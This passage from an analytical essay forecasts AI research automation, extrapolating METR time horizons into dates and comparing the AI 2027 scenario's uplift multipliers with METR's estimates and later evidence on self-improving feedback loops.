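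People are also giving AI more valuable work. Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, based on about 400,000 sessions and what similar freelance jobs pay.

Licklider expected computers to plot the graphs and look up the references for a paper, but not to write it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that language models wrote most of the first draft, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

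The interim may end earlier in mathematics than in most fields, because a program can check some kinds of proof without human help.

### Turning task lengths into dates

The most popular way to predict when the interim will end is to extend the trend in METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR devised the measure because AI systems master most tests within a few years, and scores on a new test cannot continue the trend of the old one. METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person a second to research problems that take eight hours, and plotted each model's horizon at a 50 per cent success rate against its release date.

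The number of doublings still needed is log₂(target ÷ current horizon), the same arithmetic as for Moravec's hardware dates. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, so the table starts from 16 hours in that month. METR's series since 2019 gives a doubling time of about seven months, while estimates from recent models are closer to four months.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
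|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |

The choice of doubling time matters more for longer tasks, shifting the forecast date by four months for a week's work and by almost two years for a year's work. A forecast made in early 2025 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and a seven-month doubling time would have put month-long tasks in about the middle of 2029.

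The starting point is itself doubtful, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying that Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table moves one doubling time earlier. Nobody can yet check the first row, because METR did not have enough long tasks to show whether a model had passed 40 hours in August 2026.

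The 50 per cent success rate is another difficulty. A system with a 40-hour horizon at that rate fails half of its 40-hour tasks, so somebody has to check which ones failed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizon at 80 per cent success was about a quarter of the one at 50 per cent. If later models have the same ratio, an 80 per cent standard requires two more doublings, which moves the forecast for month-long tasks to January 2028 on the faster trend and May 2029 on the slower one. Many employers would want a rate higher than 80 per cent for work that nobody checks.

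METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that are easy to score, whereas researchers spend much of a month working out what to do. Second Thoughts argued in May 2025 that the trend revealed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. Progress since then has been faster than that trend, which weakens the point about aggressive forecasts. The objection that METR's tasks differ from much of a researcher's work still holds, as the rejected research results suggest.

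### Uplift and the AI 2027 scenario

Extending a trend assumes that the pace of progress will not change, but many researchers expect AI to change it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of the research under human direction, and finally does the whole research cycle alone. They disagreed about what would follow and when. Researchers from universities were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than those from leading AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited many of them because they had published on the subject or knew other participants.

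The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave dates for such a path in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Its central quantity is a form of uplift, expressed as a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three without AI. In the scenario, better AI raises the multiplier, which brings better AI sooner.

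In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by the end of the year and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 AI becomes better than the best human programmers, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because coding is just one part of research. It then grows much faster as AI takes over choosing experiments.

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. More computing accounts for the rest. If computing grows as before, a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress about ½ + ½*m* times as fast. The scenario can then be compared with METR's findings at Anthropic.

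| Overall pace due to AI | Multiplier it implies | The scenario's date for that multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (METR's main estimate, with 80 per cent due to AI) | 2.6 | Around the start of 2027 |
| 1.3 (including other companies' models, with the same share) | 1.6 | Spring or summer 2026 |

Since METR's estimates are for October 2026, events were a few months ahead of the scenario on the first row and a few months behind on the second. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses the main estimate and puts events several months ahead of the scenario. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If METR's figure is right, these well-informed people underestimated the speedup, just as the forecasters had underestimated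 test scores.

An earlier comparison was less favourable to the scenario. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run, very roughly, at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that an AI agent would solve 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75 per cent. If the pace had stayed at 65 per cent throughout, the predicted time from publication to the superhuman programmer would have grown from 23 months to 35, moving the date from March 2027 to March 2028.

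The two comparisons can both be right, because the first covers 2025 and the second mostly covers 2026. But the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario, and its single percentage depends on a judgment about how to average scores, company revenues and other very different quantities. METR is independent of the scenario, but it studied only one company. Neither comparison tests the scenario's most important claim, about what happens after machines can do most of the programming.

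That claim depends on how strongly the improvement feeds back on itself. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judged that the feedback loops in AI research were still too weak to sustain themselves. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further gain of 5 per cent, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The gains add up to 20 per cent (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). If each gain is *r* times the size of the one before, and *r* is below 1, the total is the first gain divided by (1 − *r*). If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and the process no longer depends on people adding new ideas.

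If *r* were one half, the loop would double the progress from any given human effort, so even a true doubling at Anthropic would not contradict Cunningham and colleagues. It is still unknown whether *r* is rising. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. In a "naive extrapolation" that assumes no such obstacle appears, thezvi puts full recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors without people) possibly less than a year away.

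OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Taylor's date for the first networks, this target is partly a schedule as well as a forecast, because OpenAI is funding the work. The system OpenAI describes would still operate under human supervision, so building it would not by itself end the period of human-computer collaboration.

Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes to check its methods against, and suggest watching for specific events instead. They would reconsider any forecast of slow progress if AI systems completed software projects lasting several weeks without help, or substantially automated more than half of AI research. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising at the same rate as it did from February to August 2026, it will pass 50 per cent in about February 2027. Whether that meets the second condition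 depends on how much the people supervising Claude still contribute.
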